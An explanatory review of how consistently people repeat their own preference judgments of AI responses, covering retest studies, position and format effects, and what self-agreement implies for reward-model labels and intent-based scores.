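# How consistently people judge the same AI responses twice, and what that implies for scores of user intent

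## What it means to judge the same responses twice

Developers of language models ask people to read a request and two responses to it, then say which response is better or that the two are about equal. Each answer is a preference judgment, and a recorded judgment is a label. Developers train models on these labels, and researchers use them to test automatic measures of quality. They seldom ask the same person about the same pair twice. When they do, some of the answers change, and the more answers change, the less reliable a single label is.

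### The judging task

The format varies from study to study. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, annotators could answer "tie" when they could not tell which of two responses was better, and the researchers randomized which side each response appeared on. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that draw on stored facts about the user, showed responses side by side and offered five answers, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Its participants judged responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors judge responses to requests that mostly came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to a request at once, and in a separate exercise rated single responses from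 1 to 7.

The format affects which inconsistencies can appear. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise labels, and these can't form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) because the ranking places every response above or below every other. If a form has no tie option, people who see no difference between two responses still have to pick one.

Most labels go into a reward model, a model that learns from preference judgments to give each response a score. The usual formula turns a difference in scores into a probability:

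P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

R(A) is the score of response A. When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted probability of 0.5 of being chosen, and a response that leads by about 1.39 has a probability of 0.8. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by reducing −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)) for each label. Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model, InstructGPT, to earn high scores from their reward model. If the data contain only one choice per pair, a label that the person would have reversed on a second judgment counts as much as one they would have repeated every time.

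Researchers also use labels to test automatic scores. They count how often the response a person chose from a pair also gets the higher score. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported 72.8% for its own reward model and 59.6% for a language model judging directly. Both figures come from 291 pairs in which the participant had called one response much better. The paper excluded slight preferences because people repeated them less reliably, so the percentages cover only the easier pairs.

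An intent-based score measures how well a response serves what the user wanted, and is checked against people's judgments. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that act on the user's intentions, and they measured success mainly by the preferences of their contractors, whom they had asked to infer what the writer of each request meant. They conceded that a contractor might infer wrongly. *A-IPO* (2025), a training method built around user intentions, instead uses GPT-4 to decide whether a response faithfully expresses a specified intention. A score produced this way is weak evidence about users until someone compares it with people's judgments, and the same people may judge the same responses differently the second time.

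### Disagreement between people and inconsistency within one

Between-rater agreement is the share of items on which two different people give the same judgment. Self-agreement is the share of repeated items on which one person gives the same judgment both times. Researchers routinely report between-rater agreement but hardly ever report self-agreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found 56 that reported self-agreement.

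*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that self-agreement cannot be calculated from the usual data, in which each person judges a pair of responses only once. Suppose a large crowd judges one pair this way and splits evenly. The choice probability, p, is the chance that a given person picks response A over response B on any one occasion. The even split could mean that every person wavers between the two, with p = 0.5. It could also mean that half the crowd would always pick A (p = 1) and the other half would always pick B (p = 0), or that people see no difference and pick at random because they have to choose.

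One round of labels looks the same in all these cases. A second round with the same people identifies the groups with settled preferences, because nobody in them reverses their choice, while about half of the waverers do. It can't distinguish waverers from people who see no difference unless the form offers a tie or some other way to decline to choose.

Let p̄ be the average of p over the crowd. Two strangers give different labels with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). One person gives different labels on two occasions with probability 2p(1 − p), and averaging this over people gives the overall reversal rate. The first rate exceeds the second by twice the variance of p across people, and this difference is the stable part of their disagreement. Because a variance cannot be negative, people on average disagree with one another at least as often as with themselves. The rate of disagreement between raters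 therefore sets a maximum for the overall reversal rate but does not set a minimum.

Disagreement between people is easily confused with inconsistency in one person's judgements. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound for a model trained on the labels, and attributes most of its own model's remaining error to "genuinely ambiguous samples". The figure can't support that explanation, because the experts could disagree on 28.6% of pairs either if they would reverse their own judgements that often or if they would never reverse them but want different things from a report.

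Saravanan and colleagues tested their result only on synthetic data, and it assumes that a person's two judgments are independent draws from the same p. The judgments are not independent if the person remembers Monday's answer and repeats it. Memory is a realistic concern in practice. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found, 15 did not give enough information to work out the interval between the two judgments, and most of the others repeated items within the same session.

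Some researchers rule out inconsistency by assumption. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes an objective model, in which labels are noisy samples, from a subjective model, in which every label is a valid, noise-free judgment and variation reflects differences across the population. The subjective model accounts for people with different tastes, but it doesn't obviously account for one person who prefers response A on Monday and B on Thursday.

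Measuring how often people agree with each other and with themselves does not settle what either result means. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that items are subjective when people disagree with each other but repeat their own judgments, and ambiguous or difficult when people also contradict themselves. They tested this with 16 annotators and 50 items from each of four language tasks, choosing items that had already drawn disagreement. The scheme did not match the reasons that expert readers gave for the variation, and the experts hardly agreed with each other on those reasons. High self-agreement can also mislead. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable while measuring something other than what the researcher intended.

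### Choice probability and the signs of inconsistency

A choice probability of 0.5 means that the person has no lean either way, 1 means that they always pick A, and values in between mean that they lean towards A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference, though the number alone is not enough to tell a weak preference from the effect of something irrelevant, such as the order of presentation. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use a related idea, the "primary label", which is the label a person would give most often if they judged the same item attentively many times with no memory of earlier answers. If the choice probability is 0.8, the primary label is A, and the person gives a different answer one time in five.

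People are inconsistent when they reverse their choice on seeing the same responses again, when their preferences form an intransitive cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), or when a response's position affects their choice, such as when they favor the one on the left because it is on the left.

Reversals follow directly from p. The person gives matching answers either by picking A twice, with probability p², or by picking B twice, with probability (1 − p)². Self-agreement on one pair is therefore

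p² + (1 − p)².

At p = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A person who favours A four times out of five will contradict themselves on nearly a third of repeats. (By coincidence, 68.0% is also the share of 75 repeated pairs on which ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the same response after three days.)

A person who ranks three responses A, B, C, and follows that ranking with the same probability p in each pairing, can make choices that form a cycle. They choose A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability p²(1 − p). They choose B over A, C over B, and A over C, the opposite cycle, with probability p(1 − p)². The total probability of a cycle is therefore p(1 − p), half the chance of a reversal.

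| Choice probability p | Self-agreement | Chance of a reversal | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Using the same p for all three pairings is a simplification. A and C are furthest apart in the ranking, so the person would probably follow it more often when comparing those two, and cycles would be rarer than the table shows. Still, one observed cycle is poor evidence that a person has no ranking, because someone who has one but doesn't always follow it will sometimes produce cycles too.

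A single p can't describe a person whose choice depends on position. Suppose the person picks A with probability 0.9 when it is on the left and 0.7 when it is on the right. If sides are assigned at random, the average is 0.8, which on its own looks like an ordinary preference for A. Repeating the pairs barely reveals the effect, because self-agreement averages 0.70 when the sides stay the same and 0.66 when they swap. Researchers have to compare how often people choose A in each position. Random swapping, as used in *HREF*, stops position from favouring one model over another in the totals, but the effect remains in the individual labels.

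### A hundred pairs, judged on Monday and Thursday

If a person judges 100 pairs of responses on Monday and the same 100 on Thursday, with no tie option, and makes the same choice on 80 of them, their self-agreement is 0.80.

Some of those matches would have happened by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) defines kappa as (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the person chose A for half the pairs on each day, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60.

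Kappa also depends on how evenly the person's choices are split between the two labels. Suppose the researcher records choices as "longer response" and "shorter response", and the person chose the longer one 80 out of 100 times on each day. Chance agreement is now 0.68, and the same 80 matches give a kappa of about 0.38. If the letters A and B are assigned at random instead, the split is close to even and kappa returns to about 0.60, although the person chose the same responses. A kappa for repeated judgments is therefore hard to interpret without the raw self-agreement and the split.

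If people can choose a tie, researchers have to decide whether a change from "A" to "about the same" counts as a reversal. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* checked only whether the person preferred the same response both times and ignored changes in strength. With ratings, researchers usually report test-retest reliability as a correlation, but James warns that correlation misses a constant shift. If a person rates every response one point lower the second time, the correlation is 1 and their preferences between responses are unchanged, but none of their ratings match.

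Even without ties, the rate of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about eight points either way, because it comes from only 100 pairs. Memory can also inflate it. If the person remembered 30 of Monday's answers and repeated them, only 50 of the other 70 matched, a rate of 0.71.

A self-agreement rate of 0.80 also doesn't determine the choice probabilities behind it. Gordon and colleagues solve the self-agreement formula for p, which gives p ≈ 0.89 if every pair is equally hard. But a person who always makes the same choice on 60 of 100 pairs and chooses at random on the other 40 would also average 80 matches, 60 from the first group and 20 from the second. Two judgments per pair cannot distinguish these two cases. More repeats of each pair could, but few studies can collect them. Gordon and colleagues instead pool the repeats of items on which annotators disagreed to a similar degree, assuming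 that such items have similar reversal rates.

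## How often people reverse their own judgments

Very few researchers have asked people to judge the same language model responses twice. In the most direct retest, ten people judged 75 pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in 68% of pairs. When 16 people repeated a simpler text-labeling task after two weeks, they gave the same label 74% of the time. Both figures depend on how long the researchers waited and which items they repeated.

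### Designing a retest

People asked to judge again too soon can repeat their earlier answers from memory, which makes self-agreement too high. If the gap is too long, some people will have changed their minds for good reasons or forgotten the instructions. In the papers that *Consistency is Key* reviewed, the gap between judgments made in separate sessions ranged from a few minutes to a year.

Two of the reviewed papers deliberately varied the interval between judgments. Li and colleagues (2010) had people repeat a word-alignment task, matching words in a translation to words in the original, after one week, two weeks and a month. Consistency fell steadily as the interval grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people repeat sentiment ratings after intervals from a few minutes to a few days, and also found less consistency at longer intervals. Fading memory or a real change in how people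 judge could explain this pattern. Memory probably isn't the whole explanation for Li and colleagues' result, since few people will remember individual word alignments for weeks. Under either explanation, a self-agreement rate is hard to interpret unless the interval is reported with it.

Ties cause a different problem because researchers can count them in several ways. Suppose a person repeats 100 comparisons in which they first preferred one response. They prefer the same response in 70, switch to the other in 10, and call 20 "about the same". Self-agreement is 70%, but only 10% of the choices reversed, and if the ties are excluded, self-agreement is 87.5% (70 of 80). A researcher could defend any of these percentages as the main result, so readers can compare studies only if the researchers give all the counts.

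Sorting the repeats by the first answer has a less obvious effect. Suppose a person judges 100 pairs with no tie option. On 50 pairs they have a clear favorite and always pick it, calling it "much better" 80% of the time and "slightly better" otherwise. On the other 50 they pick at random and say "much better" 40% of the time. This person would repeat every choice on the clear pairs and half of the choices on the rest, a gap of 50 percentage points.

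The researcher can't see which pairs are clear and has to sort by the first answer. The "much better" group then holds 40 clear pairs and 20 answered at random, for a self-agreement of 50 out of 60, or 83%. The "slightly better" group holds 10 clear pairs and 30 answered at random, for a self-agreement of 25 out of 40, or about 63%. The gap has shrunk to about 21 points. The sorted figures are still the right ones for deciding how far to trust a "much better" label, but they understate how much more consistently the person judges clear pairs than unclear ones.

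The number of repeats per person also matters, particularly for screening out unreliable judges. Ghafouri and colleagues advise repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to estimate a person's consistency reliably. That seems optimistic, because for someone whose long-run self-agreement is 70%, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 20 points. About one time in twenty, that person would repeat their original judgment on 10 or fewer of the 20 items, a chance-level result that Ghafouri and colleagues take as a likely sign of having no preference. Twenty repeats per person can still give a good estimate for a whole group.

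### Text labels after two weeks

*Consistency is Key* found 56 papers that report self-agreement, over half of them about machine translation. Many of these are overview papers from WMT, a series of workshops at which people judge the output of competing translation systems. They date from 2007 to 2021, which makes WMT the longest record of people judging the same system outputs twice. The review lists these papers but not their self-agreement rates, which would in any case be only a rough guide to how consistently people judge answers to open-ended requests. A translation has to match the meaning of a source text, while a good answer to an open-ended request can take many forms, so people may well repeat their judgments more often on translations.

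The retest in *Consistency is Key* used simpler material. People in the United States labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, then labelled the same items again two weeks later. In the offensive language task, they decided whether a text was offensive. In the sentiment task, they labelled a text positive, negative or objective. In the entailment task, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and in the anaphora task, whether an expression referred to anything. Thirty people began, and the results come from the 16 who completed both rounds of all four tasks.

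| Task | Possible labels | Between-rater agreement | Self-agreement | Kappa for self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% | 0.27 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% | 0.17 |
| Entailment | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% | 0.28 |
| Anaphora | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% | 0.22 |
| Overall | | 66.7% | 74.2% | 0.23 |

People disagreed with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time, and they did so even on tasks that researchers usually treat as having right answers. Two different people disagreed 33.3% of the time. If the two rounds were independent, only the 7.5-point difference reflects stable differences between people.

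The kappas show much less consistency than the percentages. A self-agreement of 74.2% and a kappa of 0.23 together imply that roughly two thirds of the repeats would have matched by chance, which happens when people give one label far more often than the others. This estimate is approximate because both numbers are averages, but it means that 74% is a poor guide to how consistently people judged the same responses. Between different people, the average kappa was 0.04, barely better than chance.

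Self-agreement over the full datasets would probably be higher than 74.2%, because the researchers chose items that had already drawn disagreement. But if the 14 people who dropped out were less careful than the 16 who stayed, 74.2% could be too high. The 16 all had similar levels of self-agreement, so a few careless people can't account for the result.

### Model responses after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to addressing how stable users' judgments of model responses are, because its participants judged answers to their own requests. For each request, one of three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3.1-Pro or Claude-Opus-5) wrote two responses, one with access to stored facts about the participant and one without. From 100 candidate pairs per participant, a language model selected the 15 that differed most in substance because of those facts. Participants then picked the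 answer they would prefer to receive.

Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, making 75 repeat judgments in total. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which suits small samples, and assume the pairs are independent.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Self-agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60 to 84% |
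| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41 to 74% |
| All pairs | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57 to 77% |

Even the overall interval is too narrow, because the 75 pairs are not independent. If some people are more consistent than others, seven repeats from one person carry less information than seven from different people. A correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person would widen the interval to about 54 to 82%. The 16 people in *Consistency is Key* had similar rates of self-agreement, which suggests that the correlation may be small, though their task was different. The main dataset has 87 participants after exclusions, and the ten who returned may have been more conscientious than the rest or keener on the task, which no formula can correct for.

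The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences is the paper's reason for testing its reward model only on strong ones. The difference is in the expected direction and may well be real, but these numbers don't establish it. The 95% interval runs from about 7 points in favor of slight preferences to 37 points in favor of strong ones, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six (p ≈ 0.17). Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 150 repeated pairs of each kind, and more if results cluster by person.

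The 29 pairs with slight preferences are too few to show how stable those preferences are. Someone who chose sides at random and called a tie 18% of the time, the rate in the main dataset, would match their earlier side on 41% of repeats. The interval for slight preferences extends down to 41%, so the result is compatible with no stability. It is also compatible with slight preferences being as stable as strong ones.

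How the paper handles ties affects all three rates. The 46 "much better" and 29 "slightly better" pairs add up to 75, so none of the pairs counted in the retest was a tie the first time. In the main data, participants called 148 of 821 pairs about the same. A random draw of 75 would contain about 13 or 14 ties, and almost certainly at least one. Either the researchers repeated only pairs where the person had picked a winner, or they left ties out of the count. The retest therefore doesn't show whether people who see no difference on one day still see none three days later.

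Ties in the second session are more of a problem, because a move from "A slightly better" to "about the same" seems to count as a mismatch even though the person didn't reverse their choice. The paper does not break down the 24 mismatches. If none were ties, people reversed 32% of their choices. If people called ties in the second session at the 18% rate of the main data, 13 or 14 of the mismatches would be ties and 10 or 11 would be reversals. People would then have agreed with themselves on about 83% of the pairs where they picked a winner both times. Ties were probably rarer than that on pairs where the person had already picked a winner, so the figure would be between 68% and 83%. Without a breakdown of the mismatches, this range is still a guess.

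The screening of the pairs also limits how far the result generalizes. Responses that differ in substance are easier to tell apart than near-identical ones, so the screening could raise self-agreement above what ordinary pairs would give. But responses with very different content can still be similar in quality. All of these pairs also differed in their use of personal facts, which people may judge more or less consistently than qualities such as accuracy or tone.

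The requests can also become outdated. In one of the paper's published examples, a participant wanted to know when to work on a presentation due the next day. Anyone judging that pair of responses in a later session has to imagine a need that has passed. This problem affects any study that uses people's own histories, and a longer interval between sessions would make it worse.

For these reasons, 68% is a rough first estimate. Even so, it suggests that people's choices between responses are unlikely to be almost perfectly stable. A true self-agreement of 90% lies well outside the interval, even after allowing for clustering, unless most of the mismatches were moves to a tie.

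### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Repeats can also occur by accident in data not collected as a retest. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM, a dataset built from 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it.

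Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated replies to nearly identical messages, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They report 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (19.9%). They narrowed these to 44 cases in which the message, reply and model were identical. In the most striking case, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") scores of 10, 50 and 100.

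The 44 cases show that large gaps occur, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases where the scores were at least 15 points apart. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many identical replies the same people rated less than 15 points apart, which the paper doesn't report. One person's ratings of the greeting "Hi there!" could also account for three of the 44 cases, because the paper counts pairs of ratings, and three ratings of one reply make three pairs, with gaps of 40, 50 and 90 points.

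The 19.9% figure isn't a self-agreement rate either. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had both the same message and the same reply. In the other 71, the person was nearly always rating two different replies to the same message, so giving different scores was not a contradiction.

The paper's other numbers are hard to reconcile with this one. The average gap across the candidate pairs is 23.7 points. If 547 of the 683 pairs had gaps below 15 points, the remaining 136 would have to average more than 60 points to produce that figure, yet the gaps in the 44 identical cases average only 35. In an appendix, 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues matched pairs by the similarity of the messages, and PRISM's design produces up to about 67,000 pairs of replies to a single message, so many of the 43,933 are probably pairs of that kind. The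 share of inconsistent pairs goes from 20% to 55% depending on which pairs count as repeats, and neither number is an estimate of how often people reverse themselves.

The 15-point cut-off also has a weakness, because Ghafouri and colleagues set it at about one standard deviation of a person's score shifts. If shifts follow a bell curve, roughly a third of them will exceed the cut-off however consistent people are. Scores can also shift without preferences changing, as when a person marks every reply lower the second time.

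Whether the identical cases are true repeats depends on how people saw the replies. Kirk and colleagues report that a participant's opening message drew replies from up to four models. The participant rated all of them, and the model with the highest score continued the conversation. In every later turn, the participant rated two replies sampled from that model. People rated a reply on its own only if the other models had failed to respond.

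A greeting rated beside three worse replies may deserve a higher score than the same greeting beside three better ones, particularly when the scores determine which model stays. Earlier turns also matter. In one of the 44 cases, a participant discussing slavery gave a model's agreement to change the subject scores of 90 and 59. If the conversation had moved on between the two ratings, the reply could have been more welcome at one point than at the other.

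Some of the 44 may not have been separated in time. Two samples from one model can be identical, especially since Kirk and colleagues had instructed the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, and the participant would then have rated two copies in a single turn. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, but some of their examples suggest otherwise. In one, the participant thanks the model for "very helpful advice", the reply mentions investing money, and the scores are 100 and 50. It seems more likely that the participant rated two copies in one turn than that they typed that sentence in two conversations and got the same reply both times.

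If two copies of a response appeared on the same screen, different scores for them would still be odd, but they would not mean the participant had changed their mind. Some participants may have rated one copy and skipped the other. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

That explanation doesn't fully account for the greeting. The opening turn showed at most one reply from each model, and later turns showed two, so three ratings of the same model's reply must come from at least two turns. A participant therefore saw "Hi there! How can I help you today?" more than once and scored it very differently. The turns were probably close together in time, since participants typically held six conversations and the whole task, including a survey, took 70 minutes on average. Ghafouri and colleagues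 then sort the 44 cases by likely cause, which assumes they are repeats.

The same paper's second dataset, PluriHarms, is even less informative about how often people reverse their own judgments. People rated how harmful requests were and never judged a model's response twice. The "repeats" were requests with different wording, so the 36% inconsistency rate (240 of 673 pairs) reflects sensitivity to wording and to real differences between requests.

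### What a larger retest would need

A proper retest of preferences would cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of five people who each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgment. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgments and $250 to a budget of $5,000. If self-agreement were 68%, as in the three-day retest, 500 independent repeats would give a margin of error of about four points.

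But with only five people, the repeats would be far from independent. At a correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the margin of error grows to about 14 points, no better than for the 75 pairs from ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If 100 people repeated five pairs each, the same 500 judgments would have a margin of about five points. Such a study would give a far better estimate of how often people in general reverse their choices, but it could not identify which individuals were unreliable.

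## How order and question format change the choice

If a researcher shows someone the same pair of responses twice but swaps their order the second time, a change in the person's choice may be due to the swap, or the person might have chosen differently anyway. The same uncertainty arises when people rate responses in one round and choose between them in the other.

### Position effects and carry-over

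A position effect occurs within a single comparison. A person may lose patience halfway through the second response and favor the first, or favor the second because they have just read it.

Carry-over occurs when earlier comparisons shift later judgments. After five poor pairs, a mediocre response can look good. On repeats, carry-over is mainly memory. People who remember which response they liked will probably pick it again wherever it appears. If they only remember clicking on the left, they may click on the left again. Repeating the click raises self-agreement when the order stays the same and lowers it when the order changes, so it looks just like a position effect. Putting many other items between a pair and its repeat reduces both memory effects.

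### Separating order from ordinary wavering

Suppose a person picks response A with probability p₁ when it comes first and p₂ when it comes second. If the repeat reverses the order, the two answers match with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If the order stays the same, self-agreement is p² + (1 − p)² as before, with p₁ in place of p when A is first both times and p₂ when it is second both times. Averaging these two cases and subtracting the reversed-order figure leaves

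(p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, same-order repeats match 68% of the time in one order and 52% in the other, for an average of 60%. Reversed repeats match with probability 0.48 + 0.08, or 56%, so the position effect lowers agreement by 4 points. A researcher who ran only reversed repeats would see the person change their answer on 44% of pairs and might attribute the changes to the order, although the person would have changed their answer on 40% of pairs even in the same order.

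A study can separate the effect of position from changes of mind over time by repeating some pairs in the same order and others reversed, with pairs assigned at random and both kinds mixed through the same session. Changes of mind then affect both kinds equally, so the difference in agreement estimates how much reversing the order lowers it. None of the human studies described below did this. Detecting a drop in agreement from 60% to 56% with 80% probability would require about 2,400 repeats of each kind, even if all of them were independent.

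If position has the same effect on every pair, testing for it takes far fewer judgments and no repeats. With the order assigned at random, the person in this example picks the first response 60% of the time (the average of 0.8 and 1 − 0.6). About 200 judgments would be enough to distinguish that from 50%.

Counting how often a person picks the first response understates the effect of order when the shifts run in opposite directions on different pairs. Suppose coming first raises a response's chances by 20 points on half the pairs and lowers them by 20 points on the other half. The person picks the first response exactly half the time overall, but every pair still loses 4 points of agreement. In general, the average loss is the square of the average shift plus the variance of the shift across pairs.

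### What people do when the order changes

The largest dataset with a visible lean towards one position comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). For each pair, three to five annotators chose the better response and said how much better it was. Wang and colleagues then averaged the three most similar answers. Response 2 won 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 won 36.5%. With about 9,100 pairs, this 5.1-point lean towards the second response is very unlikely to be due to chance.

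Uneven sampling is a likelier explanation. Wang and colleagues say that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, though they also suggest that annotators may favor what they read last. Most of the lean toward the second response (3.7 points) comes from pairs where one response was only "slightly better". Position would matter most on close pairs, but a small difference in quality would produce the same pattern. The helpfulness ratings lean the same way, with the second response ahead in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. These ratings can't separate the two explanations either, because annotators gave them in the same task, with both responses in front of them. If position caused the whole lean, and equally on every pair, a 5.1-point shift would lower a person's self-agreement by only about a quarter of a point.

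*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) has a better check for order effects. Its 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, compared 720 pairs of responses and separately rated each response on its own. In the comparisons, they preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. The first responses also did better when rated alone, with 23% getting the top score compared with 16% of the second responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that annotators favored the first responses because they were better. Quality probably does explain the direction of the preference, but a small position effect could still account for some of the six-point gap. Position is also hard to separate from quality in the human results of *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence in persuasion scenarios, because the correct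 answer appeared second in most of the items that people saw.

Showing every pair in both orders avoids this confusion, since each response appears in both positions. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, did this with 75 crowd workers. They used 25 questions, with 15 pairs of model answers to each. Three workers judged each pair in both orders, which gave 1,125 reversed repeats. The workers had to choose the answer that was more coherent given the question and a reference answer, and they could not call a tie.

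Koo and colleagues counted a pair as biased if a worker who saw it in both orders picked the same position each time, and so chose different answers. They report a human rate of 20% for the position with the higher rate. Someone choosing at random would pick the first position twice on about 25% of pairs and the second position twice on another 25%.

The single figure of 0.20 doesn't determine the size of the position effect. A person picks the first position twice with probability p₁(1 − p₂) and the second position twice with probability (1 − p₁)p₂. These add up to the reversal rate, and their difference is the position effect, p₁ − p₂. If the larger rate is 0.20, the smaller could be anything from 0 to 0.20. The workers therefore agreed with themselves on 60% to 80% of pairs, and their average shift was between 0 and 20 points. A person with no position effect who picks the better answer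 72% of the time would also score 0.20. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) gives both rates for language models used as judges (15.0% and 4.2%), which implies an average shift of about 11 points towards the first response.

Carry-over could also have affected the human result. Each worker judged all 30 pairs in one task. The pairs all concerned the same question, and some answers appeared in more than one pair. Workers could easily have recognized an answer and remembered their opinion of it. If so, 60% to 80% overestimates how often they would agree with themselves after a longer gap.

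*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and spaced its repeats better, but its eight annotators rated how similar two responses were, on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three pairs again with the order reversed and at least 12 other items in between, which makes 24 repeats for each type of rating.

| Rating | Same score on the reversed repeat | 95% interval (Wilson) |
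|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 47 to 82% |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 55 to 88% |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 60 to 91% |

No rating moved by more than one point. Two different annotators came within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time, so people were more consistent with themselves than with others. But they were rating how similar two responses were, which has no obvious reason to depend on which comes first. The result may not apply to preferences, which require a person to favor one response. Qiu and colleagues also didn't repeat any comparisons in the same order, so the ratings that did change could reflect ordinary inconsistency.

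### Ratings and rankings

Changing the question format raises the same difficulty as changing the order. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had crowd workers rate responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and had other workers compare the same responses in pairs, choosing one or calling them equal. For the ratings, they counted the higher-rated response as the winner. The two formats gave the same result on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

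Thirteen workers gave the ratings and a different thirteen made the comparisons, and the analysis pooled three workers' answers in each format. Some of the mismatch between formats must therefore come from differences between people, so it doesn't isolate one person's inconsistency. Much of it also comes from ties, since one format gave a winner and the other a tie on 45.0% of pairs, while the formats gave opposite winners on another 14.2%.

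Pooling the ratings may have added to the ties. In a separate check of agreement between workers, Bansal and colleagues averaged three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number, which turns both 4.67 and 5.33 into 5. If they did the same when comparing formats, rounding would have created some of the ties.

In that separate check, Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others, all using the paired format, and gave half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring ratings against rankings by the same rule gives 63.1% (40.6% full agreement plus half of the 45.0% where only one format produced a tie), so the two formats agreed with each other about as well as workers using the same format did. The comparison between formats used pooled answers on both sides, which should agree somewhat more often than one person agrees with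 a pooled answer. Format may therefore still have some effect, but the 40.6% figure makes it look much larger than the evidence supports.

Bansal and colleagues explain the mismatch between ratings and comparisons by saying that people attend to different qualities in each format, but their examples differ on which format favors density. In the abstract's example, people rated the denser response higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In an example from the main text, raters penalized a response for its density, while people comparing responses preferred it for the same reason. A more systematic finding is that the two responses had closer ratings when the formats produced opposite winners than when they produced the same one, but ordinary inconsistency in people's judgments would also produce this pattern.

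Dsouza and Kovatchev come closer to measuring individual inconsistency because the same annotators judged the same responses in both formats, at different times and with the items reshuffled.

| Result across the two formats | Bansal and colleagues (different people, pooled) | Dsouza and Kovatchev (same people) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both | 40.6% | 60% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 28% |
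| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 12% |

When Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators picked a winner in both formats, they picked the same one 77% to 83% of the time, depending on how many of the matches were ties. The corresponding figure for Bansal and colleagues is 66%. The responses came from different datasets, but the gap is in the direction we would expect if differences between people explain part of the earlier result.

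Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things, since the same people judging the same responses should otherwise agree with themselves more often. The 60% agreement doesn't show this without repeats in the same format, because it is also lowered by the wavering that would have occurred had the annotators repeated the same comparison. Setting ties aside, the formula for position also applies to format. A person who picks A 80% of the time in one format and 60% in the other agrees with themselves only 4 points less often across formats than within them, on average. Unless the format changes preferences drastically, most of the 40% mismatch probably comes from wavering and from moves into or out of a tie.

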